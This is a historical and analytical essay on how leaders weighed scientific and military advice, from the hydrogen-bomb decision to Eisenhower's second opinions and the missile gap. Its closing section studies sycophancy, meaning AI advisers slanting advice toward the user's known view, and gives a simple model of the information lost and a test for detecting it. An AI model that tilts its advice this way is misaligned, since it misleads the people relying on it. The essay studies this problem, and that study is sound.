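The first stage lasted less than six weeks. The day after his announcement, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had spied for the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs had known anything useful about the Super, because there had been so little to know. Even so, fear of what Fuchs had passed on helped push Truman to the next stage, his secret order of 10 March, without any test result.

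The design scientists had in mind in January 1950 proved inadequate. Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam devised one that worked in 1951, and the United States tested it on 1 November 1952. The device weighed 82 tons and exploded with the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT. The committee's estimate of a better than even chance of success within five years had held up, though the successful design relied on an idea that nobody had in 1949.

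### Was the refused advice right?

York's defence of the committee rests on the dates of later tests. He imagined that the United States had renounced the Super and that the Soviet Union had not followed its example. In August 1953 the Soviet Union set off its first bomb to use fusion, with a yield of a few hundred thousand tons of TNT, about the same as a fission bomb the United States already had. York assumed that this test would have provoked an American crash programme, with better computers than were available in 1950 and the results of the booster research.

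| | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's "worst plausible" case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's "most probable" case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the most probable case, the Soviet test would have come later because Soviet scientists would not have had the American explosion of 1952 to spur them on or its fallout to analyse. Even in the worst case, York argued, a few months either way would not have mattered. Turning a successful test into a stockpile takes years, and the United States had more factories and far more fission bombs.

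There are several objections. Strauss lacked York's hindsight, and in 1949 he could reasonably fear that the Soviet programme was nearly finished. York's most probable case also depends on how much Soviet scientists learned from the American test, which York had to infer. The hope that the Soviet Union would follow an American example also looks weak. Acheson asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Bundy writes in The New York Review of Books that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant gave solid reasons for the hope, and he found no sign that the Soviet government hesitated.

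York's argument does not depend on Soviet restraint, however. He thought delay might have kept the Super from being invented until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and could negotiate over it. He put the chance at much less than even but thought the benefit worth a small risk. If the chance was 10 per cent, the formula for adopting advice requires the gain to be more than nine times the loss. York therefore has to show that the loss would have been small, and he uses the dates as evidence. The political damage Bundy foresaw would make the loss larger.

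Acheson was probably right to reject the argument from example, but that was not enough to refute the committee's recommendation. The committee had also argued that existing atomic bombs were protection enough, which could justify the recommendation on its own, and York's chronology supports that claim.

### Von Neumann's missile committee

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician at Princeton, supported the hydrogen bomb and was fiercely anti-communist. He is linked with two drastic proposals of the early 1950s: a crash programme to build long-range missiles and an early attack on the Soviet Union. Only the first became policy. Since the adviser was the same, a difference in competence does not seem to explain the different outcomes.

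In March 1953 he and Teller told an air force advisory board that by 1960 a hydrogen bomb could weigh less than a ton and explode with the force of a million tons of TNT. Gainor (2011), in *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, explains why this mattered for Atlas, a rocket the air force was slowly developing to reach the Soviet Union from the United States. Engineers had struggled to meet a requirement that it land within 1,500 feet of its target. The new bomb would be about 50 times as powerful as the fission warhead first planned for Atlas. By DuBridge's rule, its radius of destruction would be about 3.7 times as large, so the rocket could miss by nearly a nautical mile and do the same damage. A lighter warhead also needed a smaller rocket.

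Bernard Schriever, an air force officer in the audience, took the idea to Trevor Gardner, who handled research for the air force secretary and already wanted a faster missile programme. They sought confirmation from a panel on nuclear weapons, but von Neumann chaired it. In October 1953 Gardner set up an eleven-member committee, again chaired by von Neumann, to review long-range missiles. He later recalled choosing members who could influence sceptical officers. Two of them, Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, owned the company the air force hired to give the committee technical support.

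None of these bodies was an independent second source. Better confirmation came from the test of November 1952, which had shown that the bomb worked in principle, and from a study by Bruno Augenstein, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the air force. He finished the study in November 1953, before he briefed von Neumann's committee, and reached similar technical conclusions.

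The committee reported on 10 February 1954. It halved the expected weight of the warhead to 1,500 pounds and allowed a missile to miss its target by two or three nautical miles, more than the stronger explosion alone would justify. It wanted a new organisation to run the project and expected a usable missile in six to eight years.

Von Neumann's committee relied on his judgement about bombs but moderated his views on the Soviet Union. The first draft had contained stronger language about Soviet missiles, but the intelligence was thin, and the members insisted on saying only that a Soviet lead could not be ruled out. He added a personal statement of his "grave concern". His concern was reasonable, since the first Soviet intercontinental missile and Atlas both began flying in 1957.

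In March 1954 the air force gave the missile high priority. A military service made that decision, so it does not show a president following von Neumann's advice. Historians disagree about what led to it. Edmund Beard stressed the changes that the new Eisenhower administration made at the Defense Department, while Gainor gives more weight to the new bombs. Both may be right, since the decision required a technical argument and someone like Gardner to press it.

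### The call for an early strike

The evidence that von Neumann proposed preventive war is a remark. Jules Lobel, a law professor at the University of Pittsburgh, writes that in 1950 von Neumann said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Lobel doesn't say whom von Neumann was speaking to or on what occasion. He also lists the physicist Leo Szilard among the supporters of preventive war, which Gene Dannen, who has researched Szilard's life, flatly denies. Galison and Bernstein write that Szilard vehemently opposed the hydrogen bomb and wanted the United States to make the Soviet Union a generous peace offer. The quotation from von Neumann could still be accurate, and it fits his known views. But there is no sign that he ever formally advised a president to wage preventive war, so no president can be said to have refused that advice from him.

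Others did raise preventive war with the White House. Preventive war means attacking a country that is not about to attack, to stop it from becoming a threat. In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, Gentile (2000) found the nearest thing to a formal proposal in a report on the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. Karl Compton, a physicist and president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, headed the board that wrote it. In December 1947 the board concluded that the United States should redefine aggression and be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious harm.

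The Joint Chiefs sent the report to Truman with these paragraphs in brackets so that he could consider them carefully. They did not argue against the proposal but acknowledged that it was a political decision for him. Secretary of Defense James Forrestal explained in a covering letter that the paragraphs would make it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order an atomic strike to prevent an atomic attack. Truman never made this official policy.

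The argument became more urgent once the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the case that American superiority was at its peak and would soon shrink, because a couple of hundred Soviet bombs could destroy the centres of American industry. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post.

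### How two administrations ruled it out

NSC 68, the policy review Truman's advisers wrote in April 1950, rejected preventive war on both moral and technical grounds. It called such a war "generally unacceptable to Americans" and argued that an atomic attack alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender and would leave its armies able to overrun most of Europe and Asia. The Harmon Report, a military study of 1949, had estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of the country's industry, but might unite its people and strengthen their will to fight.

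Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against using this as evidence of what Truman thought in the late 1940s, since he was describing those years using later ideas about deterrence. American war plans at the time aimed to win a war by quickly destroying Soviet industry. General Anderson's removal is firmer evidence of the government's position in 1950.

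Eisenhower returned to the question privately in September 1953, when he wrote to John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, about an arms race that might never end. He reasoned that if the cost threatened to drive the country into war or dictatorship, its leaders would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start the war at the best moment.

In a draft policy statement of December 1954, the National Security Council (1954) accepted most of the premises behind preventive war. It judged that the Soviet Union would almost certainly be able to strike a crippling blow at the United States within about five years, and that only an agreement with Moscow or "large-scale military action" could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. But it called starting such a war unacceptable to the United States and its major allies, and wrote that both "must reject the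 concept of preventive war".

The National Security Council disagreed with the advocates of preventive war about what would follow once both sides had enough bombs. The advocates assumed that a Soviet Union able to cripple the United States would sooner or later do so. The council expected it to hold back as long as American bombers could survive a first blow and retaliate. Expertise in bomb design could not settle this disagreement about how Soviet leaders would behave. The technical doubts of 1950 had also weakened by then, since the council's drafters believed that the United States could already inflict massive damage. The council still rejected preventive war, which suggests that political and moral reasons had become more important.

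### Why some proposals got through

| Proposal | Main advocates | Could leaders try it in stages? | Support inside government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renounce the hydrogen bomb | Majority of the General Advisory Committee | Reversible, but perhaps too late | Lilienthal and two wavering commissioners | Refused |
| Develop the hydrogen bomb | Strauss, Teller, McMahon | Yes, up to a test | Joint Chiefs, Defense Department | Adopted |
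| Speed up the long-range missile | Von Neumann's committee | Yes | Gardner, Schriever | Adopted |
| Attack the Soviet Union first | Some officers and officials | No | No lasting support at the top | Refused |

Technical competence does little to explain whose policy advice leaders followed in these cases. The committee whose advice was rejected in 1950 included some of the best physicists alive, and nobody seriously disputed its estimate. Von Neumann's competence did help the case for the missile, because the decision depended on how light and powerful a bomb could be, a subject he knew. But it gave him no special knowledge of whether bombing the Soviet Union would bring a tolerable peace.

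Three of the four cases fit the explanation that leaders accept proposals they can try in stages and refuse those they cannot. They could cancel a missile after a failed test, but they could not start bombing Moscow and then reconsider. The exception is the proposal to renounce the Super, which Truman refused even though Smyth thought renouncing the bomb would be easier to reverse than building it. Perhaps leaders consider what would happen if they stopped half-way. Stopping a weapons programme costs money, whereas ending a renunciation after a Soviet success would have meant publicly admitting a dangerous mistake.

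Moral objections failed against the hydrogen bomb but had some force against preventive war, perhaps because they were more widely shared. Matthews himself said that starting a war would reverse a democracy's traditional attitude. But few Americans outside a circle of scientists and officials thought that a bigger bomb crossed a new moral line. In a poll taken around Truman's announcement, 73 per cent supported building it and 18 per cent did not. About half preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first, though, so voters might have accepted something closer to what Fermi and Rabi proposed.

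Allies mattered most for preventive war. Early American war plans depended on air bases in Britain and elsewhere, and in 1954 the National Security Council still wrote that American strategy relied on allies to provide them. The United States therefore could not easily start a war those allies opposed, but they had much less control over what American laboratories built.

The presence of a powerful sponsor matches all four results, but officials also choose to sponsor proposals they expect to succeed and drop losing ones, as Smyth and Pike seem to have done. Four cases are too few to distinguish between five explanations, especially when two of the cases are opposite answers to the same question. The comparison between von Neumann's two proposals is weaker still, because he made one in an official report with ten colleagues and the other in a remark.

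### When "outside your field" is a good answer

Patrick Blackett, the physicist who had criticised Cherwell's bombing figures, advised the British government in 1945 not to make an atomic bomb. Prime Minister Clement Attlee reportedly replied that Blackett was a distinguished scientist but a layman in political and military matters.

Attlee's objection was reasonable on political matters. The British Academy paper *The Nuclear Certificate* describes the British bomb as at least as much a political weapon as a military one. Ministers wanted influence in Washington and a safeguard in case the Americans left Europe. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told a meeting in October 1946 that Britain had to have a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". A physicist had no special authority on whether these aims justified building the bomb. The objection is weaker on military matters, because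 Blackett had spent much of the war analysing operations for the navy.

Attlee was a layman too. He later said, in an account quoted by the British Academy, that in August 1945 he knew only that the atomic bomb was bigger and far more powerful than other bombs. Within weeks he was telling his ministers in a memorandum that "only a bold course can save civilisation" (The National Archives, *‘Only a bold course can save civilisation’*). He also continued to hear Blackett's views on politics. In November 1946 Blackett sent him a promised note on what policy to adopt if international talks on atomic energy broke down (Blackett, 1946, *Blackett's copy of letter to Clement Attlee, Prime Minister*). The ministers who took the final decision met on 8 January 1947, according to the British Academy.

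A leader can reasonably tell an adviser "that is outside your field" when the reply is aimed at a particular premise and the leader has someone better placed examine it. Acheson came close to this in 1949. He met Oppenheimer, listened to his argument that restraint would set an example, and rejected it because of what he knew about the Soviet government, without needing to doubt Oppenheimer's physics.

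The objection that an adviser is speaking outside his expertise becomes an excuse when a leader uses it against only one side. Teller and the physicists who campaigned with him for the Super also made claims about Soviet intentions and national survival, and they had no more training in diplomacy than Oppenheimer. The Joint Chiefs told Truman that it was folly to argue whether one weapon was more immoral than another, though soldiers are not experts on morality either. No profession has final authority on morality, so a leader has to weigh the argument itself.

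That reply is also poor if the proper experts have not done the work. In mid-November 1949 Robert LeBaron, the Pentagon's link with the Atomic Energy Commission, admitted that military analysts had not thought deeply about how they would use the Super or what it would add to existing bombs. The commission had asked its scientists the same questions three weeks earlier.

Finally, some premises involve two fields. Fermi and Rabi's proposal to renounce the bomb by agreement was diplomatic, but it was practical only if the United States could detect a secret test. Acheson could judge whether Stalin was likely to keep such an agreement, but he needed a physicist to tell him whether a secret test would be detected. A leader who set aside everything the scientists wrote about diplomacy would have lost that information.

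## Getting a second opinion: how Eisenhower tested drastic proposals

In 1957 President Eisenhower had to decide whether to stop testing nuclear weapons, and eminent physicists gave him opposite advice. They disagreed partly about whether the United States could detect a secret Soviet test, a question he could not judge for himself. He had other scientists examine it, which Truman had barely had time to do in January 1950.

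### What a second source adds

A second adviser is useful only if he might disagree with the first. He needs separate information, no stake in the proposal, and access to the leader. In 1942 Tizard had his own figures on bomber production but no way to reach Churchill. Sinclair had access to Churchill, but he wanted the bombers.

Suppose a leader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and asks an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time. If the adviser supports the claim, the chance that it is true rises to 80 per cent, or odds of 4:1. If a second, independent adviser with the same accuracy also supports it, the odds rise to 4 × 4, or 16:1, which is a 94 per cent chance. If the second adviser merely repeats the first, the chance stays at 80 per cent.

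Most advisers fall in between. Suppose the second copies the first adviser half the time and judges independently otherwise. Both will support a true claim with probability 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72, and a false one with probability 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12. The odds are then 6:1.

| Second adviser | Chance the claim is true if both support it | Chance the second objects when the first is wrong |
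|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 94% | 80% |
| Copies half the time | 86% | 40% |
| Always copies | 80% | 0% |

A second adviser can copy the first without meaning to, since two physicists who rely on the same intelligence estimate will share its mistakes. A leader who needs to be more than 90 per cent sure before acting, and who mistakes a copied opinion for an independent one, would adopt a proposal he or she should refuse.

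### Three teams in a basement

Eisenhower's first large experiment with organised disagreement was about strategy. In May 1953 he met John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, in the White House solarium, and they decided to have rival approaches to the Soviet Union worked out in full. Hudson (2023), in *Solarium at 70*, describes what followed. Three teams of officials and outside experts spent six weeks in the basement of the National War College in Washington, each developing a position that the administration had assigned to it:

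- Team A, under the diplomat George Kennan, took containment, the policy Kennan had himself formulated under Truman.
- Team B, under Major General James McCormack, proposed drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and threatening a major military response if Moscow crossed it.
- Team C, under Vice Admiral Richard Connolly, looked for ways to roll back communist gains, including covert and military action.

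On 16 July all three briefed Eisenhower and his senior officials. The National Security Council then worked the results into a policy paper, which it finished in October. A 1956 Fortune article called the outcome a blend of A and B, so the most aggressive course was rejected after a full hearing.

Project Solarium gave each course an advocate who had to make the best case for it. This arrangement makes it harder for a department to place its favourite option between two absurd alternatives, a trick Kissinger later complained about. But a debate among Americans could test only their reasoning, not tell Eisenhower anything new about what Soviet leaders would do. It also didn't settle his mind completely, since he was still asking Dulles about preventive war in September.

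The exercise also had less influence than its present fame suggests. Hudson found that the administration hardly mentioned it again and never made it a standard procedure. Most of the documents stayed secret until the mid-1980s, when historians were already revising their low opinion of Eisenhower, and the exercise's reputation rose along with his.

### The clean bomb

On 24 June 1957 Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, brought three physicists to the White House: Edward Teller, Mark Mills of Livermore, and Ernest Lawrence, who had founded the radiation laboratory at Berkeley. Eisenhower saw them at the request of Congress's atomic energy committee. They told him that with more tests they could build "clean" hydrogen bombs. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, and most of the fallout comes from the fission, so a bomb with less fission would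 spread less fallout. If they were right, a test ban would prevent the United States from making its weapons less harmful to bystanders.

The historian Gregg Herken describes the meeting in the notes for chapter nineteen of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. After 40 minutes Eisenhower liked the idea so much that he suggested sharing the technology with "the other fellow". Outside the office, Teller asked an aide to tell the president that this would be unwise. Two days later Eisenhower predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, going further than Teller and Lawrence, who had claimed only 96 per cent.

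Simple arithmetic would have shown that a 5-megaton bomb drawing 4 per cent of its energy from fission still has a fission yield of 200,000 tons of TNT, more than ten times the whole explosion at Hiroshima. Herbert York, who then ran Livermore, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one. The clean designs weighed six tons or more, far too much for the missiles the country was planning. Even a bomb with no fission would make the surrounding earth, air and water radioactive, because fusion releases large numbers of neutrons. York had written to the commission about the subject in October 1956, eight months before the meeting. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had warned that making bombs cleaner meant making them less powerful, but Strauss ignored him.

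Eisenhower took his questions to the wrong person. Strauss ran the agency that built and tested the bombs, and he had brought the three physicists to the president in the first place. In July Eisenhower telephoned him to ask what "96 per cent clean" meant, according to the notes of a *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957). Strauss recorded in *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1957) that in August the president refused to decide on the next tests or the disarmament talks without hearing his opinion.

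Another physicist, I. I. Rabi, had already had some influence on Eisenhower. In August 1956 Eisenhower told Strauss that the country could accept a test ban because Rabi had assured him that American weapons were better than Soviet ones. When Strauss later defended very large bombs, Eisenhower objected that a 40-megaton weapon would do only about 50 percent more damage than a 10-megaton one, because the effects grew with the cube root of the energy. Herken sees Rabi's influence in this remark. Eisenhower's figure was about right for the radius of destruction, since the cube root of four is about 1.6, but the area destroyed would be about 2.5 times as large.

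### Could anyone monitor a test ban?

On 29 October 1957, 25 days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, Rabi told Eisenhower, with Strauss present, that the government's science advisers believed the warhead for the new Soviet long-range missile had a defect. They thought a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, within several miles of the warhead, would make it detonate early and weakly. Rabi wanted the United States to start building a defence that exploited this defect, and to consider stopping nuclear tests at once, before Soviet scientists found it.

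The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) shows how Eisenhower handled the clash. Strauss questioned the assumptions. Rabi said accepting Teller's and Lawrence's views had been a great mistake. Eisenhower replied that both men were eminent in their field, and asked whether the two groups respected each other. Rabi answered only that they had known one another for at least twenty years. Eisenhower wanted the rival scientists to meet and look for a common view, including on whether the Soviets could test without detection. He also wanted the secretary of state to consider what allies would think of such a sudden reversal.

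Rabi was not impartial either. In 1949 he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and argued that the United States could detect another country's tests. Eisenhower needed a group drawn from both camps or from neither.

On 3 November, Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to the new post of special assistant for science and technology. According to the Eisenhower Library, he moved an existing science committee into the White House on 21 November. This was largely the group Rabi had spoken for, so the move mainly gave existing advisers better access to Eisenhower rather than bringing him new ones.

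In January 1958 the committee's disarmament panel asked for studies of what each side would lose by stopping tests and whether anyone could monitor a ban, and Eisenhower ordered them. The physicist Hans Bethe chaired the working group. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* lists all its members, who included people from the Pentagon, the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and both weapons laboratories. One was Harold Brown of Livermore, where Teller worked.

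The group reported to the National Security Council in March. It thought about 70 stations inside the Soviet Union and China could detect and identify all but some small underground explosions, if inspectors could visit suspicious sites and aircraft could sometimes fly over them. Earthquakes were the main difficulty. Of some 2,500 tremors a year above a certain size, the stations could identify 88 per cent as natural, which left about 300 that might be bombs. Among larger tremors, only about 35 were doubtful.

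Rabi had spoken of half a dozen stations and Harold Stassen, the president's disarmament adviser, of eight or twelve. The group's figure of 70 was much closer to Teller and Lawrence's estimate of several score. But the group also found that such a system would make cheating very risky, except with small weapons, and this finding undercut the claim that no inspection could work. The group could not agree on whether a ban would help or harm the United States militarily, and it made no recommendation.

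The science committee met in Puerto Rico in April and concluded that a test ban would preserve an American technical lead that continued testing would erode. According to the President's Science Advisory Committee (1959), its members wanted an agreement as soon as possible after Hardtack, the series of tests planned for that summer. Bethe later said they had not asked for an earlier halt because the Pentagon and the commission would never have accepted one. Even independent advisers may limit a proposal to what they think others will accept, leaving the leader unaware that it is a compromise.

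Eisenhower changed course over the following months. In March he was still planning a clean-bomb demonstration for United Nations observers, but he cancelled it in July. That summer American and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed that a monitoring system was feasible. In August he offered to suspend tests for a year once negotiations began, which they did on 31 October. The scientists had removed the technical objection that made such an offer look reckless, but they weren't the only influence. The Soviet Union had announced its own halt in March, and Dulles was worried about opinion abroad.

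Part of their answer was wrong. In the autumn of 1958, new American underground tests showed that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts at Geneva had thought. Teller had predicted this. In *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss*, Strauss (1958) wrote that Teller reminded him in December of a warning Teller had given in July. Teller had misled Eisenhower about clean bombs but was right about detection, so a leader who had stopped listening to him altogether would have lost a useful check. To its credit, the science committee published a correction in January 1959. The test-ban talks were still deadlocked in July 1960, and the treaty that three nuclear powers signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

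### The Gaither report

While Rabi was arguing for a halt to tests, another panel was telling Eisenhower to spend far more on defence. The civil defence agency had asked for more than $30 billion to build shelters, and in the spring of 1957 Eisenhower asked a group under H. Rowan Gaither of the Ford Foundation for a second opinion. The group widened its study to cover all of American defence. Its report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, reached the National Security Council on 7 November, four days after the launch of the second Sputnik.

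The panel warned that the country could be "critically vulnerable" to Soviet missiles by the end of 1959. It proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years. Some $19 billion was for the most urgent measures, such as protecting the bomber force and building more missiles. The panel wanted 600 intercontinental missiles by 1963 instead of 80, and 240 intermediate-range missiles instead of 60. The other $25 billion was mostly for fallout shelters. The extra spending averaged nearly $9 billion a year, when the annual defence budget was about $38 billion.

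Eisenhower accepted the cheaper military items, and in January 1958 he asked Congress for about $1.3 billion more for the current year, chiefly for missiles, warning radar and dispersing bombers to more bases. He refused the national shelter programme and the deficits that the full plan required. Dispersing bombers would reduce the damage from any surprise attack, whether the Soviet Union had ten missiles or several hundred, but the case for 600 missiles and a shelter for everyone depended much more on the forecast of Soviet missile numbers.

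Eisenhower also had intelligence about that forecast that the panel did not know about, according to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik*. U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union from high altitude since 1956, and the pictures showed no preparations for a first strike and no large missile force. Eisenhower could not tell the public this without admitting that American aircraft were violating Soviet airspace.

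Eisenhower's confidence could still have been misplaced. The aircraft had covered only part of the country, as the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop later pointed out, and a photograph taken in 1957 could not show what Soviet factories would build by 1960. The CIA, which ran the flights, still expected a large Soviet force. Eisenhower had also weakened his second source by asking the panel how much danger the country was in while withholding the pictures, which were some of the best evidence. When someone leaked the panel's findings to the newspapers, he had to resist public alarm without being able to explain why. Hudson writes that the leaks led Eisenhower to doubt the panel's effectiveness.

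### A chemist inspects the war plan

In November 1960, Eisenhower sent his second science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha, where Strategic Air Command officers were finishing the first combined plan for nuclear war. The navy had complained that the air force was inflating the number of targets, but the navy had its own missiles and budget to protect. Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had designed explosives for the wartime bomb, had no weapons programme to defend. He knew how to check the damage calculations and had the president's authority to see them.

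*The Origins of Overkill* (Rosenberg, 1983) recounts the finding that the planners were assigning far more weapons than their aims required. They counted damage from blast but ignored fire and fallout, and they demanded such high certainty of destruction that they assigned several weapons to the same target. If each weapon has a 75 per cent chance of reaching its target, two give a 94 per cent chance that at least one arrives and four give 99.6 per cent, so the last two add less than 6 percentage points.

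Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) describes a test that any president could follow. George Rathjens, one of Kistiakowsky's assistants, looked for a Soviet city that resembled Hiroshima and found that the plan assigned it one 4.5-megaton bomb and three 1.1-megaton bombs. The largest alone had about 300 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. By the two-thirds rule that DuBridge had used in 1949, it would destroy about 45 times as much area as the Hiroshima bomb did.

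Eisenhower told his naval aide that the findings frightened the devil out of him, but he approved the plan anyway. He had about two months left in office and no alternative, and Kistiakowsky himself thought the plan was the best available for the moment. A review that comes after the alternatives are gone can inform a leader but leave him little he can change.

### Organising disagreement

The political scientist Alexander George turned this sort of practice into a theory. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he argued that presidents should manage disagreement among their advisers rather than try to abolish it, listening to competing advocates and then judging between them. He set three conditions. No side should have far more influence, information, staff or skill in argument than the others. The president or a deputy must oversee the process and correct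 it, for example by finding someone to argue for an unpopular option. There must be enough time for real debate.

The clean-bomb meeting failed by these standards because Eisenhower heard three advocates for testing and no opponents. The studies of 1958 came much closer to meeting the standards. Kistiakowsky's inspection met the first condition reasonably well but not the third.

George did not explain why a leader should want partisans instead of one fair-minded investigator, but Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole did in *Advocates* (1999). In their model, a leader expands a programme if only favourable evidence turns up, cuts it if only unfavourable evidence does, and leaves it alone if both kinds or neither turn up. The leader can base an investigator's reward on the decision but cannot see how hard the investigator looked.

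If one investigator works on both sides of the question and is rewarded when the programme stays as it is, the investigator can earn the reward by finding nothing. If the reward comes when the programme changes, the investigator will find evidence for one side and stop, because evidence for the other side would cancel it out. Two advocates, one paid for expansion and the other for cuts, both have a reason to keep looking, and each can expose what the other has left out.

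A second opinion works when the leader can verify the evidence. Another laboratory could check York's figure for the weight of a clean bomb, but a leader who hears two confident opinions about Soviet intentions may be no wiser. Giving each side a paid advocate can also make a weak case look as strong as a good one.

### Real and appointed dissenters

A leader with no natural opponent can appoint one. Experiments suggest that this helps, though less than real disagreement does. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, David Schweiger and colleagues (1986) had groups of business students work on a company's strategy. Groups with an assigned critic produced better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again.

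In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared people who sincerely held a minority view with people assigned to argue it. Sincere dissenters prompted more and better solutions, even when the group knew that the appointed critic privately believed the view. This suggests that the label itself accounts for some of the difference, since listeners can treat an appointed critic's objections as part of a game.

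Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, had about 200 managers and other employees discuss an investment in small groups and choose further articles to read. Groups whose members all began with the same preference mostly chose articles that supported it. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. These groups met for about an hour and had little to lose. An adviser who sincerely opposes a president may lose his job, so real dissent is probably scarcer in government than in a laboratory.

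A leader can also treat a sincere dissenter as if he were only playing a role. George Ball, the under secretary of state, sincerely opposed President Lyndon Johnson's escalation of the war in Vietnam. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia in the same administration, recalled in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) that Ball's colleagues came to treat him as the in-house devil's advocate. Ball was satisfied to have spoken, the others felt they had heard the opposing case, and the escalation continued.

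Testing every proposal takes time. A year passed between Rabi's visit and the suspension of nuclear tests. Rabi had wanted to stop the Soviet Union from correcting its warhead, but both countries kept testing bombs during that year. McGeorge Bundy, who became national security adviser in 1961, called the system he inherited from Eisenhower "too big, too formal, and too paperbound", and the Kennedy administration dismantled much of it.

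### When everyone is wrong together

The worst failure of outside advice in Eisenhower's time involved hundreds of experts. After Sputnik, the air force, the CIA and the RAND Corporation came to believe in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. *The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report* draws on the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND analyst, who recalled official predictions of several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961. Ellsberg, who was in his late twenties, worked 70-hour weeks in his first summer there, reading secret studies late into the night, and did not join the pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect.

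RAND's analysts were clever and argued fiercely with one another, but they argued about what to do, and nearly all of them took the intelligence estimates as given. Adding more such people helps very little. If each adviser's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* advisers has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

As *n* grows, the variance of the advisers' average estimate falls towards ρσ². If the correlation is 0.5, averaging any number of advisers is no more accurate than averaging two independent ones. At 0.8, the limit is equivalent to 1.25 independent advisers. The same formula applies to a leader who asks several AI models trained on much the same text.

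Army and navy intelligence officers gave lower figures, which were nearer the truth. But both services competed with the air force for money, so it was easy to attribute their doubts to self-interest. A leader who listens only to disinterested sources can miss a correct objection from an adviser's rival.

Satellite photographs settled the matter in 1961. Ellsberg wrote that they showed four Soviet intercontinental missiles ready for use, compared with about 40 American ones. The official estimate that September allowed for 10 to 25 launchers, still a small fraction of what the experts had predicted. By then Eisenhower had left office, and John F. Kennedy had campaigned for the presidency on the missile gap.

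## Sycophancy: AI advisers that lean towards the user's view

The experts who believed in the missile gap agreed with one another because they relied on the same estimates. Advisers can also agree with a leader because they are rewarded for it. The economist Canice Prendergast modelled this in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). In the model, a firm wants a worker to investigate something but cannot check the answer against the truth, so it judges the worker by how closely the answer matches the manager's own finding. This gives the worker a reason to investigate, because the manager's finding also depends on the truth. But it also gives the worker a reason to guess what the manager thinks and shift the report towards that.

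A simplified version shows how much information the leader loses. Suppose a leader and an adviser each estimate some quantity, with random errors that have a variance of 1. The adviser also picks up a hint of the leader's estimate, with an error variance of *v*, and earns a reward for reporting something close to that estimate. The adviser's own estimate differs from the leader's by two errors, a variance of 2, while the hint differs from it by only *v*. The most rewarding report weights each by its precision:

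report = (*v* × own estimate + 2 × hint) / (*v* + 2)

| What the adviser knows of the leader's view | Weight on the adviser's own estimate | Variance of the leader's error after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0.50 |
| A vague hint (*v* = 2) | 50% | 0.75 |
| A clear hint (*v* = 0.5) | 20% | 0.90 |
| Everything | 0% | 1.00 |

The last column assumes that the leader knows what the adviser is doing and corrects for it as well as possible. The leader can subtract their own opinion from the report, but not the adviser's mistakes in guessing that opinion. In the bottom row the adviser adds no information, and a leader who didn't know this would think that two people had independently reached the same answer.

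Prendergast's firm could pay a flat wage instead, but that would remove the incentive both to slant the report and to do the work. Leaders can also keep their opinions to themselves, which Truman failed to do before the hydrogen bomb recommendation.

### Sycophancy, politeness, obedience and agreement

Sycophancy means shifting advice towards what the person being advised already believes or wants to hear. It differs from politeness, obedience and honest agreement. Suppose a president tells an adviser that he is thinking of blockading a rival's ports. A polite adviser might say that he sees the attraction but still warn that the navy has too few ships. An obedient adviser might give the same warning and, if the president chose the blockade anyway, draft a good plan for it. An adviser who agrees because the evidence favours a blockade would also recommend one to a president who opposed it.

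One way to detect sycophancy is to keep the facts the same, change the opinion the person expresses, and see whether the substance of the advice changes. But an opinion can itself be evidence. If an admiral believes the navy has enough ships, an adviser who knows less about ships should take that into account.

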